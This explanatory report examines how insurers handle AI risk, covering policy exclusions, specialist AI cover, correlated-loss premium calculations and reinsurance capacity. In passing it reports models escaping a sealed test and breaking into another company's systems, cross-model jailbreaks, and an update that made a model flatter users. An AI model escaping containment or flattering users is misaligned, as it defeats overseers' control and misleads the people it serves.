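Few insurers allowed for any of this in their prices. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model or price AI risks, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, estimated in July that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, systems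 that act on their own, was in silent cover that no one had priced. AIUC sells AI insurance, so it benefits if businesses worry about this, but Lockton Re's description is consistent with that estimate.

Suppose a design firm pays $10,000 a year for liability insurance, and its staff start using AI, which adds $300 to its expected loss. The insurer doesn't know and still charges $10,000, so the premium is at least $300 too low, although no regulator has held it down. If the insurer excludes AI at the next renewal and keeps the price, the firm bears the $300 itself. The premium stays at $10,000 throughout, so nobody could learn anything about AI risk from it.

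### The ISO and Berkley exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that most American general liability insurers build on. In January 2026 it introduced three exclusions for generative AI that insurers can choose to add to a policy. The Big “I”, an association of insurance agents, describes them in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

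The broadest form, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, so the insurer would still pay if someone were hurt after following a chatbot's advice. CG 35 08 is for separate policies on a firm's products and finished work, and excludes bodily injury and property damage.

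All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, however small its part in the work. If a builder uses AI only to calculate the load on one beam and that beam fails, the insurer could refuse the claim. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives a similar warning about a contractor who uses AI for a single estimate. Jones Day, however, says courts traditionally read exclusions narrowly. A lawyer quoted by Carrier Management said there was no leading court decision on these clauses as of July 2026.

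W.R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, wrote a much wider exclusion for its directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability policies. The exclusion applies to any "actual or alleged" use of AI, so Berkley might be able to refuse to pay because of an unproven accusation in a lawsuit. It defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Read literally, that includes software that companies used long before chatbots, such as spam filters and credit-scoring software. The exclusion also applies to a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's material came from AI.

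In July 2026 ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Eleven days later OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped a sealed test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Even without such exclusions, existing policies may not cover a loss like this. CSIS reports that security officers were advised to check how their cyber policies define a "user", because an insurer might not pay for an agent's actions if the definition covers only employees and contractors.

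### How widely insurers use the exclusions

The best count of the ISO exclusions comes from Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors. It found 4,078 state filing records in 49 states and the District of Columbia up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were already in force. There had been none in mid-2025. There are fewer insurers than records, since a company that files in 40 states presumably appears at least 40 times. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers have filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

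An insurer is allowed to use a form that is "in force", but may not have added it to any policy. AIG, one of the largest commercial insurers, obtained permission to use such a form but told the press it had no current plans to do so. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Carrier Management that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' wording still did not mention AI. The share of businesses that have lost cover is therefore unknown, but probably still below half.

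State regulators have put up little resistance. They approved more than 80% of the requests examined by The Information, a technology news site, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that a firm that tracks filings found an approval rate of only about 41% for early 2026, but a rejection rate below 1%. The two approval rates are compatible if most of the other filings were still pending. When regulators did refuse, they objected to vague definitions or overly broad wording.

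### Who sells AI cover

Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Its specialists test a system and agree with the client on an acceptable error rate. For example, a company might sell software that reads invoices and guarantee that it misreads no more than 2% of them. If the rate rises to 5%, Munich Re can cover the company's financial loss without anyone having to sue. The premium depends on the measured error rate, so it reflects the risk, but only of mistakes that a tester can count.

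Specialist start-ups sell cover closer to ordinary liability insurance. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million per client, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, a market in which many insurers share risks. AIUC offers up to $50 million. Testudo, which went through Lloyd's programme for start-ups, launched in January 2026. Its policy covers harm from AI output, including injuries, property damage, defamation and copyright infringement.

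Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told Ross (2026) that the company can quote a price within an hour. It considers whose model the client uses, what the client uses it for, and what sort of business the client runs, and it scans American lawsuits to see where claims come from. It doesn't carry out long audits. This method lets Testudo price a hospital's chatbot differently from a shoe shop's, but gives it little basis for charging a careful hospital less than a careless one.

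Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that crude prices are still useful, because premiums that rise with a company's size and AI use discourage excessive use even if they don't reward precautions. This argument holds only if the average premium is high enough. Trout works for AIUC but did the research before taking the job.

Sellers of AI cover accept different kinds of customers. In 2024 the insurer AXA XL added AI cover to its cyber policy, including for corrupted training data and breaches of the European Union's AI Act, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. A company that only uses ChatGPT doesn't qualify. Testudo covers companies that use other firms' models and turns away those that build or customise models, which it says already have cover under their technology errors and omissions policies.

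Other insurers have added AI cover to existing products. CFC, a British specialist insurer, wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines in June 2026. PICC, China's state-controlled property insurer, is trying out a policy for AI-generated content that infringes copyright or damages a reputation. According to Rosanes, however, no admitted insurer in the United States sold a replacement in August 2026 for the cover that the ISO exclusions remove. American buyers therefore depend mainly on surplus lines insurers.

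### What the developers hold

Frontier developers keep their insurance policies private, so outsiders rely on leaks. According to Insurance Journal, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged by the broker Aon. Another source told the Financial Times that the figure was much lower. All the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI could owe in the lawsuits it already faced, mostly over copyright.

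A month earlier Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of pirating about half a million books to train its chatbot. That settlement is five times as large as $300 million of cover, though the case involved no deaths or lost homes. According to EconoFact, Anthropic is reportedly paying part of the sum itself, but it is unclear how much.

Even the $300 million gives little idea of the risk, because it is the coverage limit rather than the premium. If OpenAI paid $3 million a year for full cover up to that limit, its insurers would presumably think a total loss less than 1% likely each year, while a premium of $30 million might mean they thought it several times more likely.

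Both companies have considered using investors' money to settle claims. OpenAI had raised $60 billion by then, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). The two companies have also explored setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some of their risks. A captive sets money aside, but its premium gives outsiders no independent estimate of danger because it is paid within one group, like the premium State Farm's Californian subsidiary pays its parent for reinsurance.

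Developers also limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. If the builder with the failed beam paid OpenAI $5,000 last year and now owes an injured visitor $2 million, the builder can recover at most $5,000 from OpenAI and nothing from an insurer that has attached CG 40 47. The visitor never agreed to the cap and could sue OpenAI directly, but would have to prove that OpenAI was at fault.

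### The insurability test

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, listed nine conditions that a risk should meet before private insurers can cover it comfortably. Five concern whether insurers can calculate the risk: losses should be random, occur often enough to measure, and have a manageable average and maximum size, and the insurer should know nearly as much about the risk as the customer does. The other four are adequate premiums, acceptable limits on cover, consistency with public policy, and legality.

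Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied this test in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, written for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies. They found that, under traditional insurance models, generative AI violates the conditions on maximum possible loss, average loss and equal information.

The most an insurer can lose on a house is roughly the cost of rebuilding it. An insurer can also cap what it pays each AI client, but a fault in a widely used model could produce claims from many clients at once. Customers also know which models they use and how carefully they check them, and the insurer mostly doesn't. Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 people who make or influence corporate insurance decisions and found that demand for cover was highest among companies that had already had severe AI failures. An insurer that can't identify those companies will charge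 them the same price as everyone else, and so attract them.

CSIS illustrates the average-loss problem with a range of cases. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars over its chatbot's error, a fraudster using a deepfake took $25 million from the engineering firm Arup, and Anthropic agreed to its $1.5 billion settlement. CSIS wrongly attributes all of these to AI confidently producing false content. The Arup case was deliberate fraud, and Anthropic's was about copying books. A wide range of losses is normal in insurance, since home insurers pay for both broken windows and burned houses, but AI insurers lack a record of how often each size of loss occurs.

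Jia and colleagues call their ratings subjective. They expect AI losses to become frequent enough to measure in the medium term, and compare today's market to early cyber insurance, which also had low coverage limits. The three failures they identify concern the size of the losses and what the insurer knows about them. They do not list price control as an obstacle.

### Withdrawal without price limits

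In California, insurers wanted to charge more and the state's rules stopped them. Nothing similar seems to have happened with AI. The exclusions that insurers filed with regulators changed policy wording, not rates, and no regulator appears to have rejected a premium for charging too much for AI. Surplus lines insurers, which could have raised their prices with little interference, were among the first to exclude AI. More than two-thirds of the customers surveyed by Jia and colleagues said they would accept an increase of at least 10% for AI cover, though the researchers warn against taking this literally, and respondents didn't actually have to pay the increase.

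State rate regulation might still matter in some states. California requires prior approval of commercial insurance rates, so an admitted insurer there would need the state's consent to charge extra for AI. But insurers filed the AI exclusions in 49 states, including those with strict and lenient rate rules, so an insurer's withdrawal is not enough to show rate suppression.

The usual explanation for insurers' retreat from AI is a lack of loss data. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, who spoke in October 2026 of "very limited claim activity to date". Trout calls this explanation "distracting and misleading", because every new risk lacks a history and an insurer can test an AI system far more cheaply than a nuclear plant. Trout thinks the real problem is that AI changes so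 fast that last year's results may not apply to next year's models. The testing argument is convincing for wrong answers and misread invoices, which Munich Re already insures, but weaker for a disaster that no test has reproduced.

Insurers also know little about how their customers use AI. In a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market, insurers said their views on AI rested mostly on opinion because they collected little data on its use. This is partly their own doing, since they could ask. Beazley, a Lloyd's insurer, now asks how a company controls its AI before offering cover. The lack of information may explain why insurers exclude AI from policies sold to thousands of small businesses, where examining each customer in detail would cost more than the premium.

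Insurers' fear of losses that hit many clients at once is harder to ease by asking questions. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford one AI provider's mistake turning into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". About 40% of the AI exclusions filed in early 2026 were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a client's main policy has run out. Small mistakes are little threat to the insurers selling those policies, so the filings suggest that they are worried about very large losses, which could come from a huge lawsuit against one client as well as from many claims at once.

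Some insurers may have a simpler commercial reason to exclude AI, which is that they can sell the cover back later at their own price. About 20 years ago, insurers found that ordinary policies were covering hacking, excluded it, and then sold cyber insurance separately. This strategy would explain small limits and cautious products as well as ignorance of the risk would, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI, which could pay a very high premium, can't find enough cover. Even for a higher premium, an insurer won't risk more capital on one event than it can afford to lose.

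## How would an insurer price an AI disaster that strikes many clients at once?

An insurer that covers many users of one AI model needs enough capital to pay all of them in the same year, and holding that capital can cost several times the expected loss.

### A thousand clients and one model

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms for $10 million each against losses caused by AI, and each firm has a 1% chance a year of losing the full amount. On average, ten firms claim each year, so the expected annual loss is $100 million.

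Suppose first that the firms use different systems, which fail independently. The number of claims each year then stays fairly close to ten. More than 18 firms claim in the same year about once every 145 years, and more than 19 about once every 300. To run out of money less than once in 200 years, the standard in European Union rules, an insurer needs enough for 19 claims, or $190 million.

Part of that money comes from premiums and investors put up the rest. Suppose they want 8% a year on top of what their money earns in safe bonds, and ignore the insurer's expenses. The total premium P must satisfy

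P = expected loss + 0.08 × (resources needed − P)

which rearranges to P = (expected loss + 0.08 × resources needed) / 1.08. In millions of dollars, that is (100 + 15.2) / 1.08, or about $107 million. Investors put up $83 million and earn about $7 million a year on it.

Suppose all 1,000 firms use the same model and fail together or not at all. Each firm's chance of failure is still 1% a year, and the expected loss is still $100 million. But if the firms fail, the insurer owes $10 billion, so it must hold the whole sum to meet the same standard. The premium becomes (100 + 800) / 1.08, or $833 million. Investors put up almost $9.2 billion and earn $733 million a year.

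Expected loss makes up 94% of the premium in the first case and 12% in the second. The rest is capital cost.

A firm might sensibly refuse to pay $833,000 for cover that pays out an average of $100,000 a year. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) reworks a 2012 paper by Kousky and Cooke, who showed that people can rationally go without disaster insurance even when they know the risk exactly.

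### Changing the probability and the cost of capital

The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities. Its last column assumes that the insurer always holds the full $10 billion.

| Yearly chance of loss | Expected loss | Premium if firms fail independently | Premium if all fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 million | $12 million | $750 million |
| 1% | $100 million | $107 million | $833 million |
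| 2% | $200 million | $209 million | $926 million |

Making the disaster twenty times as likely raises the independent premium about seventeenfold but the shared-model premium by only 23%. Someone watching the shared-model premium for signs of danger could easily miss the change.

The cost of capital, by contrast, affects the shared-model premium far more than the independent one. At a 1% chance of disaster, the shared-model premium drops to $481 million if investors want a 4% return instead of 8%, and rises to $1.16 billion if they want 12%. The independent premium only moves between $103 million and $110 million. An increase in the required return from 8% to 12%, which might follow a bad hurricane season, would add more to the shared-model premium than a twentyfold increase in the chance of disaster.

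### Partly shared risk

Real clients fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose each firm has a 1% chance of a claim each year, with 0.9 percentage points coming from its own mistakes and 0.1 from a failure of the shared model. The shared failure happens about once in 1,000 years, so an insurer that holds only enough money for the worst year in 200 can ignore it. That insurer needs enough to pay 18 claims and charges its clients about $106 million in total, slightly less than if the firms had nothing in common. If the shared model does fail, the insurer owes $10 billion and has $180 million to pay it.

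Insurers can use a stricter measure, the average loss over the worst years. *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* (2026) discusses both measures. The shared failure occurs in one in five of the worst 0.5% of years, so the average loss over those years is about $2.2 billion and the premium is about $250 million. An insurer determined to pay every client in full would charge $833 million. The premiums of $106 million, $250 million and $833 million cover the same risk and differ only in how rare a disaster the insurer wants to survive.

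The capital needed for a policy also depends on what else the insurer covers. A company that mostly insures houses against hurricanes could add one AI client with little extra capital, because a storm and a model failure are unlikely to come in the same year. An insurer adding its thousandth client on the same AI model would need another $10 million of capital.

Adding clients doesn't remove a shared risk. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) simulates fleets of AI agents in which each agent does 0.15 units of harm on average through its own errors. A shared shock, which occurs 3% of the time, adds one unit to every agent, so expected harm per agent is 0.18. The average over the worst 5% of cases levels off at 0.75 as the fleet grows, because the shock occurs in three-fifths of those cases and adds 0.6 to the 0.15 from the agents' own errors.

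A correlation of just 0.01 between every pair of the 1,000 firms raises the standard deviation of yearly claims from $31 million to $104 million. A shared failure once in 10,000 years is enough to create that correlation, and no insurer could detect it in its claims records.

### How AI clients could fail together

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. AIUC, which sells AI cover, led the report, with contributors from insurers, universities and AI developers. If the 1,000 firms were spread evenly over three models that failed independently, one model would fail in about 3% of years, each failure would cost $3.3 billion, and the premium would drop from $833 million to about $340 million.

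Many businesses also keep a second provider's model ready as a backup, which reduces the risk further. But some risks affect several providers at once. Three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing that AI agents run on. Researchers have found "jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, that work on many models. A court ruling that expands liability could raise claims against every client in the same month, and a backup model would not help. Trout and colleagues note that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

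Buying from several vendors may also offer less protection than it seems to. If two vendors build on the same underlying model, an error in that model reaches the customers of both. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) makes this point about the AI that insurers themselves use.

Shared AI failures have been mild so far. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made one of its models flatter users, and withdrew it about a week later. Attacks that spread from agent to agent exist only as demonstrations. Technology outages have cost more. Industry estimates put the cost of one in November 2025 at $5 billion to $15 billion, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*.

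Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They judged dependence on a few models to be the clearest new problem for insurers. Trout and colleagues think insurers can manage the problem for now with exclusions and low limits, but expect it to grow quickly.

### Why the probability is disputed

The 1% in the example is an assumption, and a real insurer would have no record to check it against. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) concludes that AI catastrophes are too rare to show how strongly extreme losses move together, so modellers have to rely on data from cloud outages and faulty software updates. These are reasonable guides to an AI service that stops working, but less useful for one that keeps working and gives thousands of firms the same bad advice.

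Trout worries that AI changes too fast for past results to be a guide. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task an AI agent can finish alone doubles about every four months, or grows eightfold over a twelve-month policy.

AIUC's analysis of public data suggests that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew about 350% a year, so incidents per use fell by around 80% over the period. But the largest single losses seem to be growing, from a chatbot's mistaken refund promise in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. The data are noisy, and a falling rate of small mistakes is weak evidence about the risk of a failure that hits many clients at once.

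A deeper difficulty is that analysts can't list everything that might go wrong with the most advanced AI, so they can't be sure that their probabilities cover all of it. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call this deep ambiguity in *Dark Speculation*. A drug regulator, by contrast, knows what liver damage is, even if it doesn't know how often a medicine will cause it.

Experts can disagree widely even about a technology they understand. In the 1970s, a study for the US government estimated one serious accident per 20,000 years of reactor operation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that a 1981 study of nuclear insurers' premiums inferred that they expected about one per 400 years, a rate fifty times as high, and that a 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers closer to the truth. Part of the premiums may have covered the cost of capital rather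 than expected losses, in which case the insurers expected fewer accidents than the 1981 study inferred.

If the firms in the example fail independently, the premium is $28 million at the first frequency, one in 400, and $1.2 million at the second, one in 20,000. If they fail together, it is $764 million at the first and $741 million at the second, so a fiftyfold disagreement about the frequency changes the premium by 3%.

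### Charging for ambiguity

Suppose half of the insurer's advisers put each firm's yearly chance of loss at 0.1% and the other half at 1.9%. The average is 1%, so the expected loss is still $100 million. But if the pessimists are right, the higher chance applies to all 1,000 firms, so uncertainty about the probability acts like correlation between their losses. Even if the firms fail independently, the insurer now needs enough money to pay 30 claims instead of 19, and the premium rises from $107 million to $115 million.

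Many insurers probably add more than that. One that used the pessimists' figure would charge $199 million. Trout observed in 2025 that early prices for new risks tend to be high, partly because the insurer is unsure what its own wording covers. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) reports that investors in catastrophe bonds have typically earned about two to five times the expected loss, and more when the risk is new or hard to model. For a hypothetical AI bond with an expected loss of 2% a year, which is a guess, it adds four to six times that amount to reach a price of 10% to 14%.

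Trout (2024) suggests in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that part of the extra charge protects the insurer from the winner's curse. In Californian wildfire insurance the curse came from rivals with better information, but with AI it can arise when all insurers are equally ignorant. Suppose three insurers estimate the chance of loss at 0.5%, 1% and 2%, the truth is 1%, and the insured firms fail independently. The most optimistic insurer offers cover for $55 million, wins all the clients and pays out $100 million in an average year. An insurer that expects this adds a margin to its own best estimate, and the margin is larger when the insurers' estimates vary more.

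An insurer that wins business by underestimating the risk of a rare disaster may not discover the mistake for decades, and meanwhile it looks more successful than its cautious rivals. A modeller quoted in The Decoder's *Insurers turn to generative AI for catastrophe modeling* said that insurers generally buy the model that "produces a lower loss estimate" because they can then do more business. Newcomers may also underprice deliberately to win customers and collect claims data. Ambiguity can therefore raise or lower a price. Trout expects insurers to leave the market when the possible loss is too large for them to wait and learn.

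### From storm models to AI models

Insurers face the same shortage of data for storms, and they use catastrophe models to work around it. Modellers give each hypothetical storm a path, a strength and a yearly probability. They calculate the wind at every insured address, estimate the damage to a building of that type, and apply the policy's deductible and limit. A storm with a 2% yearly chance that would cost the insurer $1 billion adds $20 million to the insurer's expected yearly loss. By ranking the storms by cost, the modellers can also find the loss the insurer should expect to exceed once in 200 years.

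*From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence* (2026) treats how modellers generate the set of events as the core of catastrophe modelling. Early modellers drew events from historical statistics. The modelling company KCC now also uses atmospheric equations where statistics work poorly, according to Reinsurance News. The models' results don't depend on last year's weather. For example, in *Global insured catastrophe losses now expected to average $171 billion annually* (2026), Verisk raised its estimate of average annual losses by $19 billion after a year in which no hurricane made landfall in the United States.

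An AI model would need the same parts. For the events, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report from the modelling company CyberCube, propose six families:

- legal exposure from how developers built the model
- wrong output
- bad automated decisions
- physical harm
- criminal use of AI
- failure in the AI supply chain

The insurer needs to know which model each client depends on and what for, much as a property insurer needs street addresses. Laux and colleagues note that an outside scan can show that a company uses Anthropic's Claude but can't easily show how. Trout and colleagues add that nobody systematically tracks how many AI agents rely on the same models, cloud companies and tools.

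To estimate the damage, the insurer would have to know what a client loses if its model fails for a day, and whether a backup works. It could learn much of this by asking clients and running drills.

The probability is the hardest part to estimate, because AI modellers have no equivalent of a century of weather records or of atmospheric physics. Trout proposes causal risk modelling, in which the insurer works out the steps that lead to a disaster and estimates the probability of each. Suppose there is a 10% chance in a year that a serious flaw gets into a widely used model, a 20% chance that the developer's tests miss it, and a 50% chance that clients fail to stop the damage. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance of disaster that year. Engineers can investigate each step. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect every site and adjust each plant's premium to the findings, which agree fairly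 well with the regulator's own reports.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is reliable only if each estimate accounts for the step before it. A rushed developer may introduce more flaws and test less. If its tests miss 60% of the flaws that arise under a deadline, the chance of disaster in a rushed year is at least 3%. The method also leaves out any chain of events that nobody has thought of.

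The causal chain does help show which precautions are worth most to the insurer. In the shared-model example, better testing that halves the chance of failure cuts the premium from $833 million to $787 million. If the developer instead releases each update to a quarter of clients at a time, and stops when something goes wrong, the insurer never owes more than $2.5 billion and the premium drops to $208 million. An insurer that modeled the causal chain would have good reason to reward developers for limiting the spread of a failure, even if doing so made the failure no less likely.

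Carpenter and colleagues want to extend the list of events by having one team write detailed disaster scenarios while separate underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. The US Treasury already does something similar for terrorism. In 2024 it asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Trout and colleagues suggest that the Treasury use an attack carried out with AI as a scenario.

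Insurers' experience gives some support to this approach. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, while business interruption insurers, who hadn't foreseen long lockdowns, took heavy losses. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge.

A survey could supply the missing probabilities. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes asking independent experts and AI developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say, and the organisers pay more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. In theory, honest answers earn the most as long as most other people answer honestly. Developers would want to understate the risk, so the organisers could leave out a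 developer's own answers when they set its fee. The survey could reveal what insiders know, but if nobody knows the probability, it would only average their guesses.

### What cyber insurance shows

Cyber insurers already cover failures that spread through shared software. The NotPetya malware of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet the cyber insurance loss ratio that year was 32.4%, lower than before. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused tens of billions of dollars in US losses, of which insurers expected to pay $400 million to $1.5 billion. Premiums rose little after either event. Trout concluded in 2025 that insurers had priced such risks fairly well overall.

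Cyber loss ratios are weaker evidence than they look, partly because much of NotPetya's cost fell on property policies with no wording on malware and was never counted in those ratios. Insurers also limit or exclude the worst cases, and Trout and colleagues report that cyber policies cover only 28% of the loss in an average breach at an insured business. One 2023 estimate put insured losses from a one-in-250-year American cyber event at $30 billion, ten times NotPetya's. The loss ratios show that insurers can price medium-sized shared failures under tight limits, but, like the Californian home insurers' five profitable years, they can't confirm the price of a disaster that hasn't happened.

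Cyber insurers had one bad shock, in 2020 and 2021, when claims surged. Loss ratios climbed and premiums rose steeply. Trout blames the pandemic, since people working from home were easier to attack. Insurers could recover because the extra claims arrived over many months and most policies renew each year, which let them raise prices. If a shared AI model failed, the claims would arrive together and insurers would have no time to do this.

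### What a quoted price would reveal

Insurers told Trout that they might cover a frontier developer's catastrophe risk up to a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of about 6% to 10% of the limit. Such a percentage can be much higher than the chance of a disaster. In the shared-model example, the premium is 8.3% of the limit, while the chance of a disaster is 1%.

If investors back every dollar of cover and want an 8% return, a price of 10% of the cover implies a 2.8% chance of a total loss. If they want only 5%, the same price implies a 5.5% chance. At an 8% cost of capital, the price would be 7.4% even if the disaster could never happen, so an insurer that quotes 6% is either using cheaper capital or relying on the same money to back other policies.

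A high capital cost is a sign that one event could cause enormous losses, but it reveals little about how likely that event is. Comparing the prices two developers pay would reveal more, provided that they buy the same limit on the same terms and the insurer backs both in full. Their capital costs are then nearly the same, so most of the difference in price comes from the insurer's view of the risk. At an 8% cost of capital, a developer with a 1% chance of disaster pays 8.3% of the limit and one with a 3% chance pays 10.2%, which is about a fifth more for three times the risk.

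## How much AI loss could reinsurers, investors and governments pay?

The insurers who spoke to Trout might cover a frontier developer's catastrophe risk up to a few hundred million dollars. Insuring a larger loss requires more money from reinsurers, investors or a government. Some of these would charge a price based on the risk, and others would charge nothing until after the disaster.

### From the Los Angeles fires to COVID-19

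The broker Aon estimates that reinsurers worldwide had a record $800 billion of capital at the end of June 2026 (Wells, 2026, *Aon sees ‘more flexible’ reinsurance market in 2027 as capital hits $800bn*). Of this, $144.5 billion was alternative capital (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026, *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1*). Hedge funds, pension funds and other investors put this money directly behind insurance risks, without buying shares in a reinsurer. Nearly half of the alternative capital is in catastrophe bonds. The trade website Artemis put the bonds outstanding at $67.6 billion in late November (*Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*).

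Brokers count reinsurance capital differently. Gallagher Re's total for 2025 was $648 billion (Bolivar, 2026, *Reinsurers face pricing pressure after capital climbs to $648 billion*), while Aon's was $785 billion.

Jones puts the insured loss from the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 at about $40 billion. That is roughly twice what insurers had paid by July 2025, because it includes claims they had yet to settle. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston (not the economist Weill), argues in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that an AI catastrophe could cost as much as COVID-19 or more. He uses the estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

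| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported cover for AI risks, at most | 0.3 |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | 1.5 |
| Insured loss from the Los Angeles fires | 40 |
| Catastrophe bonds outstanding | 67.6 |
| Global reinsurance capital | 800 |
| Estimated cost of COVID-19 to the United States | 16,000 |

The pandemic's total economic cost was twenty times reinsurers' capital, which is twenty times the loss from the fires. Most of the pandemic loss was uninsured, but if one company had caused the pandemic, courts could have held it liable for a large part of the cost.

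### Why one risk can draw on only part of the capital

A reinsurer's capital backs all its contracts at once, including those covering Florida hurricanes, Japanese earthquakes and American car accidents. A reinsurer that committed all its capital to AI losses could not pay claims on its other contracts, and would lose the credit rating that its customers rely on.

S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* estimates that a year of natural disasters bad enough to happen only once in 250 years would cost 20 large reinsurers 21% of their capital on average. That is after passing on about half of the risk to other reinsurers and investors. Reinsurers therefore expose only a limited share of their capital even to the disasters they understand best.

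S&P also thinks the sector could withstand an insured loss of more than $300 billion, though reinsurers would pay only part of it. The 20 companies usually bear about a fifth of the industry's catastrophe losses, which would be $60 billion of a $300 billion loss. They bore about 22% of the loss from the Los Angeles fires, or $9 billion. Most of the rest falls on the insurers that sold the policies. For 2026 the 20 companies expect profits of about $51 billion after budgeting $21.5 billion for disasters, so they could pay about $73 billion for all disasters worldwide that year before losses reduced their capital.

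If reinsurers worldwide risked 21% of their $800 billion in capital on AI, the same share they risk on all natural disasters together, they would be risking $168 billion, about 1% of the COVID-19 estimate. They would almost certainly offer much less, because a flaw in one AI model could produce claims in Florida and Japan on the same day.

Insurers' limited ability to pay also limits what people can learn from premiums. Weil points out that insurers are themselves judgment-proof against the largest disasters, because they could not pay the damages a court might award. Suppose an insurer with $5 billion of capital covers a developer that has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion a year. The insurer can lose only its $5 billion, so its own expected loss is $5 million a year, a thousandth of the expected harm. Even if it estimates the probability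 accurately, it has no reason to charge for the rest.

### How reinsurance prices rise and fall

Reinsurers' capital fell from $675 billion in 2021 to $575 billion in 2022, according to Aon, partly because rising interest rates reduced the value of the bonds they owned. At the start of 2023, reinsurers raised prices sharply. They also raised attachment points, the level of loss above which a reinsurer starts to pay, so insurers had to bear more of the losses from each disaster.

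The broker Guy Carpenter has tracked the price of catastrophe reinsurance since 1990. Its index peaked in 2024 and had fallen 23% by mid-2026, though it was still almost 32% above its 2017 low, according to Artemis' *Guy Carpenter Global Property Catastrophe Rate-On-Line Index*. Cover that cost $10 million in 2024 would have cost about $5.8 million in 2017 and $7.7 million in mid-2026. The index fell 16% in 2026 alone, its steepest drop since the late 1990s. Attachment points have come down much less than prices, so insurers pay less for reinsurance than in 2024 but still bear more of the loss from a medium-sized disaster than they did before 2023.

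Reinsurance prices fell because capital grew while losses stayed low. According to Gallagher Re, capital rose 11% in 2025, while demand for reinsurance rose only about 1.4%. Natural disasters cost insurers $91 billion in the first nine months of 2026, the least since 2019 (Willard, 2026, *Global insured natural catastrophe losses reach $91bn in 9M’26, lowest since 2019*). A strong El Niño made the Atlantic hurricane season the quietest since 1983 (Willard, 2026, *Cat bond issuance can reach $25bn in 2026*). Bender (2026, *Viewpoint*) expects prices to stay under pressure through 2027 but thinks reinsurers will still earn more than their cost of capital.

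Most of the premium for covering a shared AI model pays for capital, which can become cheaper for reinsurers after a calm hurricane season. AI cover could therefore become cheaper in a year when AI became more dangerous. Anyone using the price of AI cover as a warning would have to track the gap between it and the price of hurricane cover from the same reinsurers.

Capital was cheap in 2026, and reinsurers had more of it than they could easily use. Bender lists cyber risk and data centres among the areas where they could grow. A general shortage of capital therefore doesn't explain why insurers wanted to exclude AI.

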